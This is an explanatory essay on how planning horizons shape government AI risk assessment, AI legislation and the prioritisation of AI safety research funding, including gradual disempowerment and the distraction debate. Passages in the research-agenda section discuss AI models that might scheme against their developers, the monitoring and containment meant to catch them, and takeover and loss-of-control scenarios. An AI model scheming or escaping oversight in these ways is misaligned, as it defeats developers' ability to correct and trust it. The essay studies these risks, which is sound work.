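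The change in October is harder to interpret. The government's attitude to loss of control changed between February and October while the windows stayed the same, which suggests that the windows were not the obstacle. But an institution with a short horizon would also pay little attention to a distant danger and start preparing once it came within a few years. Officials have not published an estimate of when loss of control might become possible, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. The chronic risk label also depends partly on time, since officials describe chronic risks as long-term challenges. A government that expected sudden AI incidents within five years might never have applied the label to AI as a whole.

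AI-assisted cyberattacks fit the British system much better. The National Cyber Security Centre expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*, and two years is also the system's window for malicious risks. The centre also blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. If a hospital needs four years to replace its old computers, it would have had to start two years before such an attack entered the window to finish in time.

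### An American law that looks thirty years ahead

The United States has tried looking much further ahead. In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of its annual defence bill. The Act covers events that could cause human extinction or seriously set back civilisation worldwide. It required the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, FEMA, to gather expert estimates of these risks for the next 30 years, forecast whether they would rise or fall over the next ten years, and list possible threats, including very unlikely ones.

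RAND, a research organisation that often works for the government, did the main analysis. Its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* appeared in October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline for the department's report. The assessment covers six threats: AI, nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. It treats AI partly as something that worsens other threats, much as British officials do. It also considers whether AI could disempower people outright, a risk close to what others call loss of control.

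A government that asked about the next 30 years was told that AI was among the greatest dangers, while one that asked about the next two and five years did not list loss of control. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, because Congress, which set the 30-year window, also told officials to include emerging technologies and very unlikely events, and set the threshold at harm to civilisation. A two-year assessment with those instructions would probably have included AI too, but with a lower likelihood.

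The Act also requires the department to add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to the federal government's emergency plans within 180 days of the report, and to test the strategy in a national exercise within another year. British officials attach duties like these to acute risks but mostly not to chronic ones.

The law's weak point is the ten-year gap between the first report and the next. An assessment of asteroid strikes over 30 years will hold up well for a decade, because the rate hardly changes. But RAND finished its chapter on AI before most of the systems that now worry governments existed, and the law doesn't require anyone to replace it until the 2030s.

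Federal measures aimed specifically at AI have had much shorter timelines. In January 2025, President Trump ordered officials to write an AI action plan within 180 days. The plan, published that July, listed more than 90 actions, which the White House expected to take in the coming weeks and months. In December 2025, another order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify the laws it considered most burdensome.

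Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 order that called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days may be enough to find out that a model is dangerous and delay its release, but it is far too short to strengthen a water company's computers against that model.

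Presidents set short deadlines partly because they want results before officials lose interest, so a 30-day deadline doesn't show that a government is planning only 30 days ahead. The 2025 action plan also included research on understanding and controlling AI systems, which could take many years to pay off. But the measures don't visibly use the long-range thinking that the 2022 Act requires, and they include no counterpart to its question about how the danger will change over the next ten or thirty years.

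### China's plan to 2030

China's government works through five-year plans, and the current one covers 2026 to 2030. AI features heavily in it, mostly as a source of economic growth. In its recommendations for the plan, adopted in October 2025, the Communist Party called for using AI across the whole economy under a programme named "AI Plus". The State Council, China's cabinet, had already set targets for that programme of more than 70 per cent adoption of intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, along with further aims for 2035.

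Safety gets less attention, and the plans for it are vaguer. The Party's recommendations call for better laws, rules for using AI and ethical guidelines, and list AI among the new fields where the state should strengthen its ability to protect national security. They set no target for any of this like the one for AI adoption, so officials in 2030 will find it harder to check whether governance has "improved" than whether nine in ten devices have AI.

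China's planners use their five-year horizon to plan for growth rather than to concentrate on AI's dangers. A government can look well ahead and still focus mainly on the benefits it hopes for. This isn't unique to China, since Britain's analysis of chronic risks repeats the economic promise of AI alongside its dangers.

China has been quicker than Britain to treat AI as a possible emergency. It revised its national emergency plan in early 2025, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, noted in *Time* that year that the plan now lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. The listing shows that a government can label AI a possible emergency without waiting for a precise forecast, though it doesn't show that anybody has trained or equipped a team to respond.

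### How long laws take to start

A law may not apply until years after a government passes it. This delay is part of a safeguard's lead time, in addition to the time the legislature took to agree.

| Measure | Starting point | When the duties begin | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | In force August 2024 | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | 3 years 4 months |
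| EU AI Act, high-risk AI built into regulated products | In force August 2024 | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | 4 years |
| Illinois, yearly independent audits of large frontier developers | Signed July 2026 | 2028 | About 18 months or more |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft in the US Congress | If it passes | Most measures 18 months later | 18 months |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If the new date holds, the Act's rules for AI in hiring will start to apply in December 2027, six years and eight months after the proposal. To have those rules ready for a particular danger, legislators would have had to plan for it nearly seven years ahead.

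The EU postponed the rules because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late and businesses had pressed for more time. How far ahead anyone was looking had little to do with it. Biased hiring software already harms people, yet legal protection against it was delayed by 16 months. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which include the most advanced systems, began on schedule in August 2025, before the rules for ordinary systems.

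Illinois was the first American state to require independent yearly audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and letting officials require limits on how fast AI abilities grow, as described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If Congress passed it in January 2027, which would be remarkably fast, most of its measures would start in July 2028. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams in early 2027, so officials might not be able to limit the resulting growth until more than a year after it began.

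International agreement adds another stage. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). That deadline is extremely ambitious by UN standards. If countries met it, they would have a text in November 2027 and would then need to turn it into national law, with waits like those in the table.

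Models change a lot in 18 months. The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether they can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first to defeat a small, weakly defended one. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that by 1 December two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network in every completed run. The institute ran these tests with the models' safeguards off and no active defenders, so real companies would be harder targets. Even so, models advanced from the easy network to the hardest in less than eight months, under half the time between the signing of the Illinois law and its first audits.

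A late start does less damage to an audit requirement than to a limit on a particular ability or amount of computing power, which could be obsolete before it takes effect. An auditor who arrives in 2028 will examine whatever models a company has then, so the requirement will not be out of date. The wait also gives auditors time to hire staff and work out what to check, and without it the first audits might be worthless.

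Governments can move faster when they already have the powers they need. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which Congress had created for other purposes, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them on 1 July. Lawfare describes the resulting arrangement as a licensing system in practice, although the president's order of that month disclaimed any licensing requirement. Broad standing powers cut the lead time to days, but they also leave companies and the public unsure when officials will use them and on what evidence. When a legislature spends years on a law, much of that time goes to settling these questions.

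## How do expected AI timelines steer safety research and its funding?

Companies and governments can only adopt safeguards that somebody has invented, and researchers must choose projects without knowing how much time they have. Many base the choice on their AI timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A five-year project is worth little if the critical period, when badly handled AI could do irreversible damage, begins in two years. If that period begins in fifteen years, a quick fix for today's models may be obsolete long before anyone needs it.

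Suppose a funder has £10 million to divide between a quick fix, ready within a year, and a five-year research programme. The critical period could begin in 2, 7 or 15 years. The invented scores below show how much good doubling each project's funding would do.

| Critical period begins in | Probability | Quick fix | Five-year programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| 7 years | 40% | 3 | 7 |
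| 15 years | 40% | 2 | 8 |
| Expected score | | 4 | 6 |

Each doubling of a project's funding adds the same amount of good, so an extra pound does less good the more a project already has. The funder gets the most from the budget when the last pound does equal good in both projects. This happens when the money is split in proportion to the expected scores, so the quick fix gets £4 million and the programme gets £6 million.

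A funder who planned only for the middle date would give the quick fix £3 million, and one who planned only for the earliest date would give it the whole budget. If the chance of a two-year arrival rose to 60 per cent and each of the other dates had a 20 per cent chance, the best split would be £7 million for the quick fix and £3 million for the programme.

Expected AI timelines alone do not justify splitting a budget. If extra money never lost its effect, the whole £10 million should go to the five-year programme, because its expected score is 6 and the quick fix's is 4. Individual researchers can go wrong by comparing only these scores. If they all pick the higher one, they all join the five-year programme and nobody works on the quick fix. To choose well, they also need to know what everyone else is doing.

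### Work now or work later?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered how the value of a year's work depends on when someone does it. (An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.) Ord's main reason for waiting was "nearsightedness", his term for how a danger is harder to understand and tackle the further off it is. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safe may discover that the danger came from something else, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

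Other kinds of work are worth more if done early. A movement heading the wrong way should change course as soon as possible, and people who learn a lasting skill early can use it for longer. Recruitment and fund-raising can compound, and Ord thought that one early hour of movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has what Ord called serial depth, meaning that each stage has to finish before the next can begin, so hiring more people at the end cannot fully make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this effect, since examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

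He suggested that research on particular risks might be less than a tenth as valuable if done immediately rather than later, while work on growing the field or setting its direction might be ten times as valuable. He assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey in which experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. He therefore recommended more recruitment, training and strategy for the next decade, and more research on particular risks after that.

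That decade ended in 2024, so Ord's schedule now favours direct research. Growth is also worth less as the deadline approaches, because a community that grows by 25 per cent a year becomes nine times as large in ten years but doesn't quite double in three.

Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that uncertainty about when AI will arrive is a reason to do some direct research now. Only the people already working on AI's dangers can help if it arrives early, whereas a later arrival would leave time for many people to work on them.

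Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared work on AI that comes "soon" (within 20 years) with work on AI that comes "later" (in 20 to 70 years). A 20-year cutoff was normal at the time. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls that before ChatGPT, "short timelines" meant perhaps 10 or 20 years. Cotton-Barratt assumed the same diminishing returns as in the £10 million example, so if one problem will receive ten times as much work in total as another, an extra year spent on it is worth a tenth as much. Researchers at the institute then estimated three ratios.

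| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI comes soon ÷ chance that it comes later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work if AI comes soon ÷ relevance if it comes later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work done by the deadline if AI comes later ÷ total if it comes soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |

The medians multiply to 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on early AI was worth about three times as much as extra work on late AI, even though the researchers thought late AI more than four times as likely. But only five to eight people estimated each ratio, and they disagreed widely. The lowest estimates multiply to about 0.1 and the highest to about 150.

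A second model reversed the result. It assumes that work on a problem attracts more work, so the total grows exponentially until AI arrives. A head start then never fades, which cancels the advantage of working on early AI, where few others will have time to help. On the median estimates, work on late AI was about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the models, and concluded only that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other and that the field might be doing too little about early AI.

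He also suggested that this might be because somebody who prepares for an event with a 1 per cent chance will look foolish 99 times out of 100, and few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably seem wasted.

### Should researchers bet on an early date?

People who favour short timelines now make Cotton-Barratt's argument about much nearer dates. They add that an early arrival would be more dangerous because the world would be less prepared, so there is more risk to remove. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, accepts both points and examines what they leave out. It compares the leverage of three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Leverage here means how much difference people could make if a given date turned out to be right, whatever its probability.

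If advanced AI arrives later, people have more time to build up money, staff and knowledge. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds much of AI safety research, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. New organisations also need time before they can spend large sums well. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, donors will struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before then.

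Forethought's less familiar objection is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the surviving world is better. Its staff estimated that the future would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if the AI transition came in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a sudden early transition is more likely to leave power with a few people. They also rated 2035 as 55 to 90 per cent better than 2045, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments, particularly China's, to have more influence by 2045.

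A researcher might be able to reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point if the date is 2035. At the upper estimate, work aimed at a 2027 date has more leverage only if the same person could reduce the risk by more than 1.5 points in that case. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately would manage this, but thinks funders have more leverage with a date around 2035. For work on other problems, such as preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, it favours dates more than ten years away.

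These percentages are judgments from what Forethought calls a rough research note, and the figure for 2045 depends on a political forecast twenty years ahead. The advice to treat labour and money differently is more robust, because a billion-dollar programme takes much longer to start than an experienced researcher does.

Money kept for later can disappear, though. In 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* used a formal model to conclude that philanthropists should probably spend more immediately. It named the FTX Foundation as one of the donors with a crucial role. The cryptocurrency exchange behind that foundation went bankrupt that November, so any FTX money set aside for safety work in 2030 would never have reached it.

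### What the agendas put first

Research agendas seldom give a probability for each date. More often they pick one date or decade as plausible and plan around it.

Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) is an early example of a safety research plan based on an expected timeline. Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic and was giving a personal view, assumed that AI able to replace people in any remote job would probably arrive this decade, if it was possible at all. Perhaps his top priority was for Anthropic to stay close to the frontier of AI, within strict safety limits, because he thought its safety work depended on access to the most advanced technology. The next items on his list were making human-level systems reliable enough to do research and building outside safeguards that would hold even if the systems tried to cause harm. He left aligning far more capable AI to a second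 stage, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", in which automated researchers would do much of the work.

Bowman also left the strictest security for the second stage. This was risky because it probably included the isolated networks that Anthropic later doubted it could finish before powerful AI arrived. But he thought developers should start some slow tasks early, such as piloting tests for the most dangerous future systems, even while the tests seemed premature, because a good test takes many attempts.

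*What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn of the AI testing group Apollo Research, set a tighter deadline. He imagined a company that expected to have AI as good as its top researchers by 2027 and would accept a delay of no more than three months. His first priorities were to keep models' written reasoning readable, monitor it closely, contain models that might be scheming against their developers, and improve tests and security. Work on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors would continue at a lower priority. He thought that, with so little time, "figuring out the fundamentals first is too risky of a bet".

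He noticed a drawback of planning this way. Some of the security a company will need when it automates its research may take years to develop but not feel urgent today, so it will be ready in time only if someone starts work before it feels urgent.

The same deadline can also lead to different plans. A reader commenting on Hobbhahn's post objected that he had assumed governments would not react in time. A plan that relied on governments, with the same 2027 deadline, would give more weight to briefing senior officials, preparing for emergencies and working out how to verify international agreements.

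Google DeepMind's researchers were less certain about the date but made a similar choice. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) thought powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and wanted an "anytime" approach, with safeguards the company could put in place quickly whenever it needed them. They favored imperfect methods that fit how developers already train models over methods with stronger theoretical guarantees that might not be ready in time. They deferred work on new dangers from superintelligence and on the possibility that a system's goals drift.

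Shah and colleagues also left out structural risks, which arise from the interactions of many people, organisations and AI systems. They did so because these risks often call for new norms or institutions, which one company cannot easily create. That reason would apply even with a 2050 deadline, so a short horizon mostly doesn't explain the omission.

The UK's AI Security Institute has put more money into theory. When it published its agenda in May 2025, its alignment team said that no known technical safeguard would be reliable past artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. The team drafts safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), looks for gaps in them, and tries to turn those gaps into well-defined problems for established fields such as theoretical computer science.

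UK AISI's £27 million Alignment Project pays outside researchers to work on such problems. According to the institute, the project funded over 60 projects in its first round and offered up to £1 million for each. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* includes information theory, and the institute deliberately chose areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated. Cotton-Barratt cited neglect as a reason to prepare for early AI. Once many researchers have moved to quick projects, neglect can also be a reason to work on theory.

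Private funders are reorganising too. EA Funds, a philanthropic grant-maker, announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that it was closing its Long-Term Future Fund and launching a Transformative AI Fund. The new name refers to a technology instead of a distant period, but the fund plans to support work with a long horizon, including work on how to govern the world after AGI and on building up research fields, which can take many years.

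### Have timelines changed what people do?

An agenda shows what its author thinks people should do. There is less evidence that timelines have changed what people do, and most of that evidence is testimony.

The best documentary evidence comes from Anthropic's alignment researchers, who described an approach for short timelines in 2025. A developer trains a model, looks for warning signs of misalignment, goes back to correct the training if it finds any, and repeats until the signs stop. The researchers were not certain that this would produce a safe model, but Anthropic reported that the idea had "already motivated major parts" of its safety research and that it was hiring for several teams to pursue it, two of them new. The jobs are real, but the explanation for them is the company's own. A company that trains models all the time might have favoured a method based on repeated training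 whatever timeline it expected.

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord recalls that when he started *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, he wasn't sure he should write it because he thought AGI might be too close. After it came out in 2020, he thought there was no time left for another book. He now believes he gave that argument too much weight. Other researchers have probably made similar decisions, but we can't tell from one recollection how many did, or whether they were right.

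Grant lengths would be stronger evidence. If timelines steer funding, grants for the same kind of research should have become shorter as funders' expected timelines shortened. Nobody seems to have published that comparison, or a count of researchers who changed topic because of shorter timelines. Calls for proposals that name a date would also be evidence. Hobbhahn asked for a prize for the best short-timeline plan, but that doesn't show that funders provide such funding.

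### The case for a mixed portfolio

Ord used simple arithmetic to reconsider the second book. A book takes about five years to have much effect, including the time to write and publish it. He puts the chance that AI transforms the world within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. If the chance were one in two, it would keep half. That is a large reduction, but a person's best project is often several times as good as their second best, so the book could still be the better choice.

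He guesses that about half of the people whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it and the rest should switch. This is partly because safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable today.

Ord's examples of slow work that succeeded include AI governance and Giving What We Can. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Giving What We Can, which Ord co-founded in 2009, encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined. These examples show how much slow projects can achieve, but not how often they succeed, since people rarely write about research fields that never caught on.

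Some work makes sense only with a longer horizon. Forethought's examples are outreach to high-school students, support for junior politicians who may later hold national office, and an AI safety community in China. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in July 2026, Ord added the example of a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless if the deadline were two years away but might be the most important project of all if it were ten. He opposes telling everyone to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two, and would rather have people specialise in different horizons so that the community as a whole covers them all.

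The main argument against starting long safety research projects now is that AI may soon do them itself. In Hobbhahn's scenario, AI does a hundred years of human safety research in less than a year. At that speed, five years of research would take under three weeks, and AI might overtake a theorist halfway through a project begun today.

This plan works only if AI that can do safety research arrives sufficiently long before AI that is too dangerous to control. Bowman thought the gap between human-level and substantially superhuman systems might be only a few months. If AI made research ten times faster, a five-year project would take six months, so it would fit within a one-year gap but not a three-month one. Developers would also have to trust the research. Hobbhahn considers it a minimum requirement that the first AI to speed up safety work substantially isn't successfully scheming against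 its users. Some of the science needed to check for scheming has to exist before that AI arrives.

Theorists can prepare for both short and long AI timelines by first defining the questions to research. Ord told Wiblin that he was impressed when AI disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry, but argued that people may still be needed to decide which questions are worth asking. Hobbhahn wondered whether researchers should write a hundred project proposals for future AI systems to carry out, and the AI Security Institute's well-defined problems could serve the same purpose. People can work on these projects themselves if capable AI researchers don't arrive soon.

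Faster research does less to speed up training and institution-building, because much of that work is waiting for other people. Suppose a ten-year programme to create an international inspection body needs five years of research, then five years of negotiation, recruitment and trial inspections. If AI did the research a hundred times faster, the programme would still take just over five years. A funder who expects AI to take over most research therefore has a reason to spend less on long research projects and start the negotiations sooner, if there is enough time to finish them.

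## Do slow-building harms and distant catastrophes crowd each other out?

Preparing for one AI danger uses money and staff that could have gone to another. Critics of catastrophe research say it draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, while some people who fear a catastrophe worry that attention to present harms draws it away from catastrophic risks. Both complaints treat slow harms and catastrophes as separate problems, but some researchers think slow harms could end in a catastrophe.

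### How small harms could add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguished two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, an extremely capable AI system causes the catastrophe abruptly. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes permanent collapse.

Her example of the accumulative route is set in 2040. AI-made fakes have ruined public debate, hackers break into household devices, governments watch almost everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, crash. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts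 grow into wars.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's societies are much more closely connected, so a failure can spread worldwide, as the disruption from COVID-19 did. That explains why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. She also offers a weaker version of her argument, in which accumulating harms lead to a catastrophe that humanity could survive. This version is easier to defend and would still give governments plenty to prepare for.

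### Losing influence while the economy grows

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route that needs no final shock. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
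3. As AI takes over the work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble spreads between systems, for example when companies use their wealth to change laws.
6. If all the systems drift the same way, people could permanently lose control of resources and events, and eventually even the means to survive.

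Every AI system in this scenario might do exactly what its owner asks, so a developer could test each model thoroughly and find nothing wrong. Kulveit and colleagues support the second step with the example of states funded by oil revenue. Governments that don't depend on taxes from their citizens have less reason to listen to them.

Ordinary economic statistics could hide the change if, for example, AI made the economy grow by 6 per cent a year while workers' share of national income fell by 2 percentage points a year. American workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues.

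| Year | Size of the economy | Workers' share | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| 5 | 134 | 50% | 67 |
| 10 | 179 | 40% | 72 |
| 15 | 240 | 30% | 72 |
| 20 | 321 | 20% | 64 |
| 25 | 429 | 10% | 43 |

Total pay rises for almost thirteen years, while the workers' share drops to about 34 per cent. A government that watched only pay and looked two years ahead would see it rising throughout the first decade. The figures are invented, and people could also live on investments or state payments. But Kulveit and colleagues think redistribution could solve the economic problem by creating a political one, because people who live on state payments depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

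Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would struggle to stop a slow-building harm even if they noticed it, because firms and countries that held back would lose to those that didn't, and the winners could use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both this account and Kasirzadeh's scenario include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the harm, such as organised opposition. Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly before the most powerful systems exist, because people will react to what they think is coming.

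Jedlička overstates the omission, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, protests and regulation. But their reasons for expecting these to fail apply mostly to the later stages, after AI has replaced the workers and the police. A general strike in year 3 of the table would still hurt employers badly, while one in year 25 might hardly matter. People would therefore have the most power to resist early on, when they had the least evidence of harm, which is a good reason to look well ahead. Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues put a probability on their scenarios, so how likely any of this is remains unknown.

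### Why a list of events leaves them out

Officials who compile a risk register have no event to score for gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk without a single responsible agent or a "single defining event". Yet risk managers are trained to look for events. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list identifying "potential events" as a standard part of the process. They also point out that an organisation decides at the planning stage which kinds of impact to emphasise, so it can exclude a slow harm before anyone estimates its likelihood.

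A longer assessment window would not fix this by itself, because officials could ask about the next thirty years and still find no event in the table of wages. A short window can be enough if officials track a level instead of waiting for an event. A finance ministry that published the workers' share every year would see it fall from the first year, without any forecast. One bad year would prove little, but five in a row after a century of stability would be hard to dismiss. Kulveit and colleagues suggest similar measures for AI's share of the economy, for the major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and for how much of what people read and watch is human work.

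Kasirzadeh's scenario fits a risk register better because it ends with an attack on power grids, which officials can list and score. But they would probably score the damage to society as it is now, while most of the damage in the scenario comes from how fragile society has become by 2040. British officials must show how chronic risks worsen emergencies, which is the right sort of correction. OpenAI's rule that a tracked harm must be immediate or irremediable has no such correction for harms that slowly become irremediable.

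*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026), by a group led from Beijing and Cambridge, proposes a different response for each kind of risk. Governments would contain fast, frequent harms promptly, and require tests and safeguards before deployment where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. For effects that build up over time, where "the intervention window is longer", the group recommends steady monitoring and early adjustment. That is sensible for most slow harms, but it could fail for gradual disempowerment, which is both slow and hard to reverse, because people might lose the ability to intervene long before the harm is complete.

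### What 272 experts expected by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked experts about both slow and sudden harms. The researchers recruited 272 people from 37 countries and asked them about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all.

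The experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was by September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts rated each risk twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and then assuming that they would add practical, cost-effective ones. These five risks had the highest average severity under the first assumption.

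| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

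Without new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; concentration of power; inequality and unemployment; and environmental harm. The last three tend to build up slowly, so asking about a five-year period doesn't automatically lead experts to overlook slow harms.

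The definition of catastrophe helps explain why. If the experts added up losses over the whole period, $20 billion a year, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of America's yearly output, would reach the $100 billion threshold. A gradual loss of political influence is much harder to measure on that scale. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have found the thresholds easier to picture for security harms than for gradual social change.

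The researchers chose five years because it was near enough for experts to use current trends and far enough away for AI's abilities to jump. That period suits a risk like an AI-assisted cyberattack, which could do all its damage before 2030, but it is a poor fit for the table of wages, where after five years total pay is up by 12 per cent and workers still get half of national income. An expert who was certain the whole table was right might still put little probability on a catastrophe by 2030. A five-year question probably also understates "loss of human agency and autonomy". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers' own summary of the study, defines this risk as covering people who hand over key decisions to AI and become less able to think for themselves.

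The horizon does not explain every low score, however. Over the same five years, overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but 8th when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. The difference may have come from the severity scale or from the wider group who picked their top three. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about ten or thirty years, so their results cannot show how the order would change.

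The probabilities call for caution because the panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and such people may be more worried than most. Only 34 of the panelists had expertise in environmental harm. The risks also overlap, so the percentages can't simply be added up. A bioweapon designed with AI, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The top five risks have average severities between 3.44 and 3.49, so their order means very little.

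### The dispute over distraction

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement whose signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The law professor Ryan Calo replied that people should spend their time on problems such as privacy, bias and environmental damage, which were already happening. The computer scientist Mark Riedl pointed out that research funding and attention are limited.

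Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) developed this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for accountable AI. They say they take long-term risks seriously but object to longtermism, which they define as the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. They argue that if we multiply even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live, the result outweighs any violation of living people's rights. They add that the 1 per cent figure is only an opinion about something that has never happened.

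They also suspect that such calculations favour dangers with short, easily modelled causes. Their counterexample is a longer chain in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weaker democracies cooperate badly, and the world can no longer deal with threats to its existence. This is close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative route. If this account is right, some work on present harms also helps to prevent a catastrophe, and the two camps have less to disagree about. Some conflict would remain, because auditing hiring software does not stop someone from stealing a dangerous model.

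Much of the case for preventing extinction holds even if future generations are not counted. A 1 per cent chance of killing the eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so a safeguard that removed one hundredth of that risk would save 800,000 lives on average. Disputing the probability is a more serious objection, because if the true chance were one in a million, the same safeguard would save only 80 lives on average. The two sides can therefore disagree completely about priorities even if they use the same planning horizon.

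The opposite argument, that present harms crowd out catastrophic ones, rests largely on how long preparation takes. Loi and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom they associate with longtermism and effective altruism, as arguing that some solutions "need to be started well in advance" of superintelligent AI. Present harms also have victims who can complain, sue and vote, while an AI takeover has none yet. A minister who always deals with the most pressing complaint may therefore never prepare for a takeover.

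Catastrophes can also compete with one another for attention. Kulveit and colleagues say that most research on existential risk from AI concerns deliberate misuse or a sudden takeover, and therefore neglects gradual disempowerment.

### What headlines do to people's concerns

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim on the public. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes their three online experiments, published in April 2025, which had more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The researchers compared how worried the groups were about catastrophes and about present harms.

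Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. People in general remained much more concerned about problems such as biased decisions and job losses than about threats to humanity's survival. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction claim, that hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about bias.

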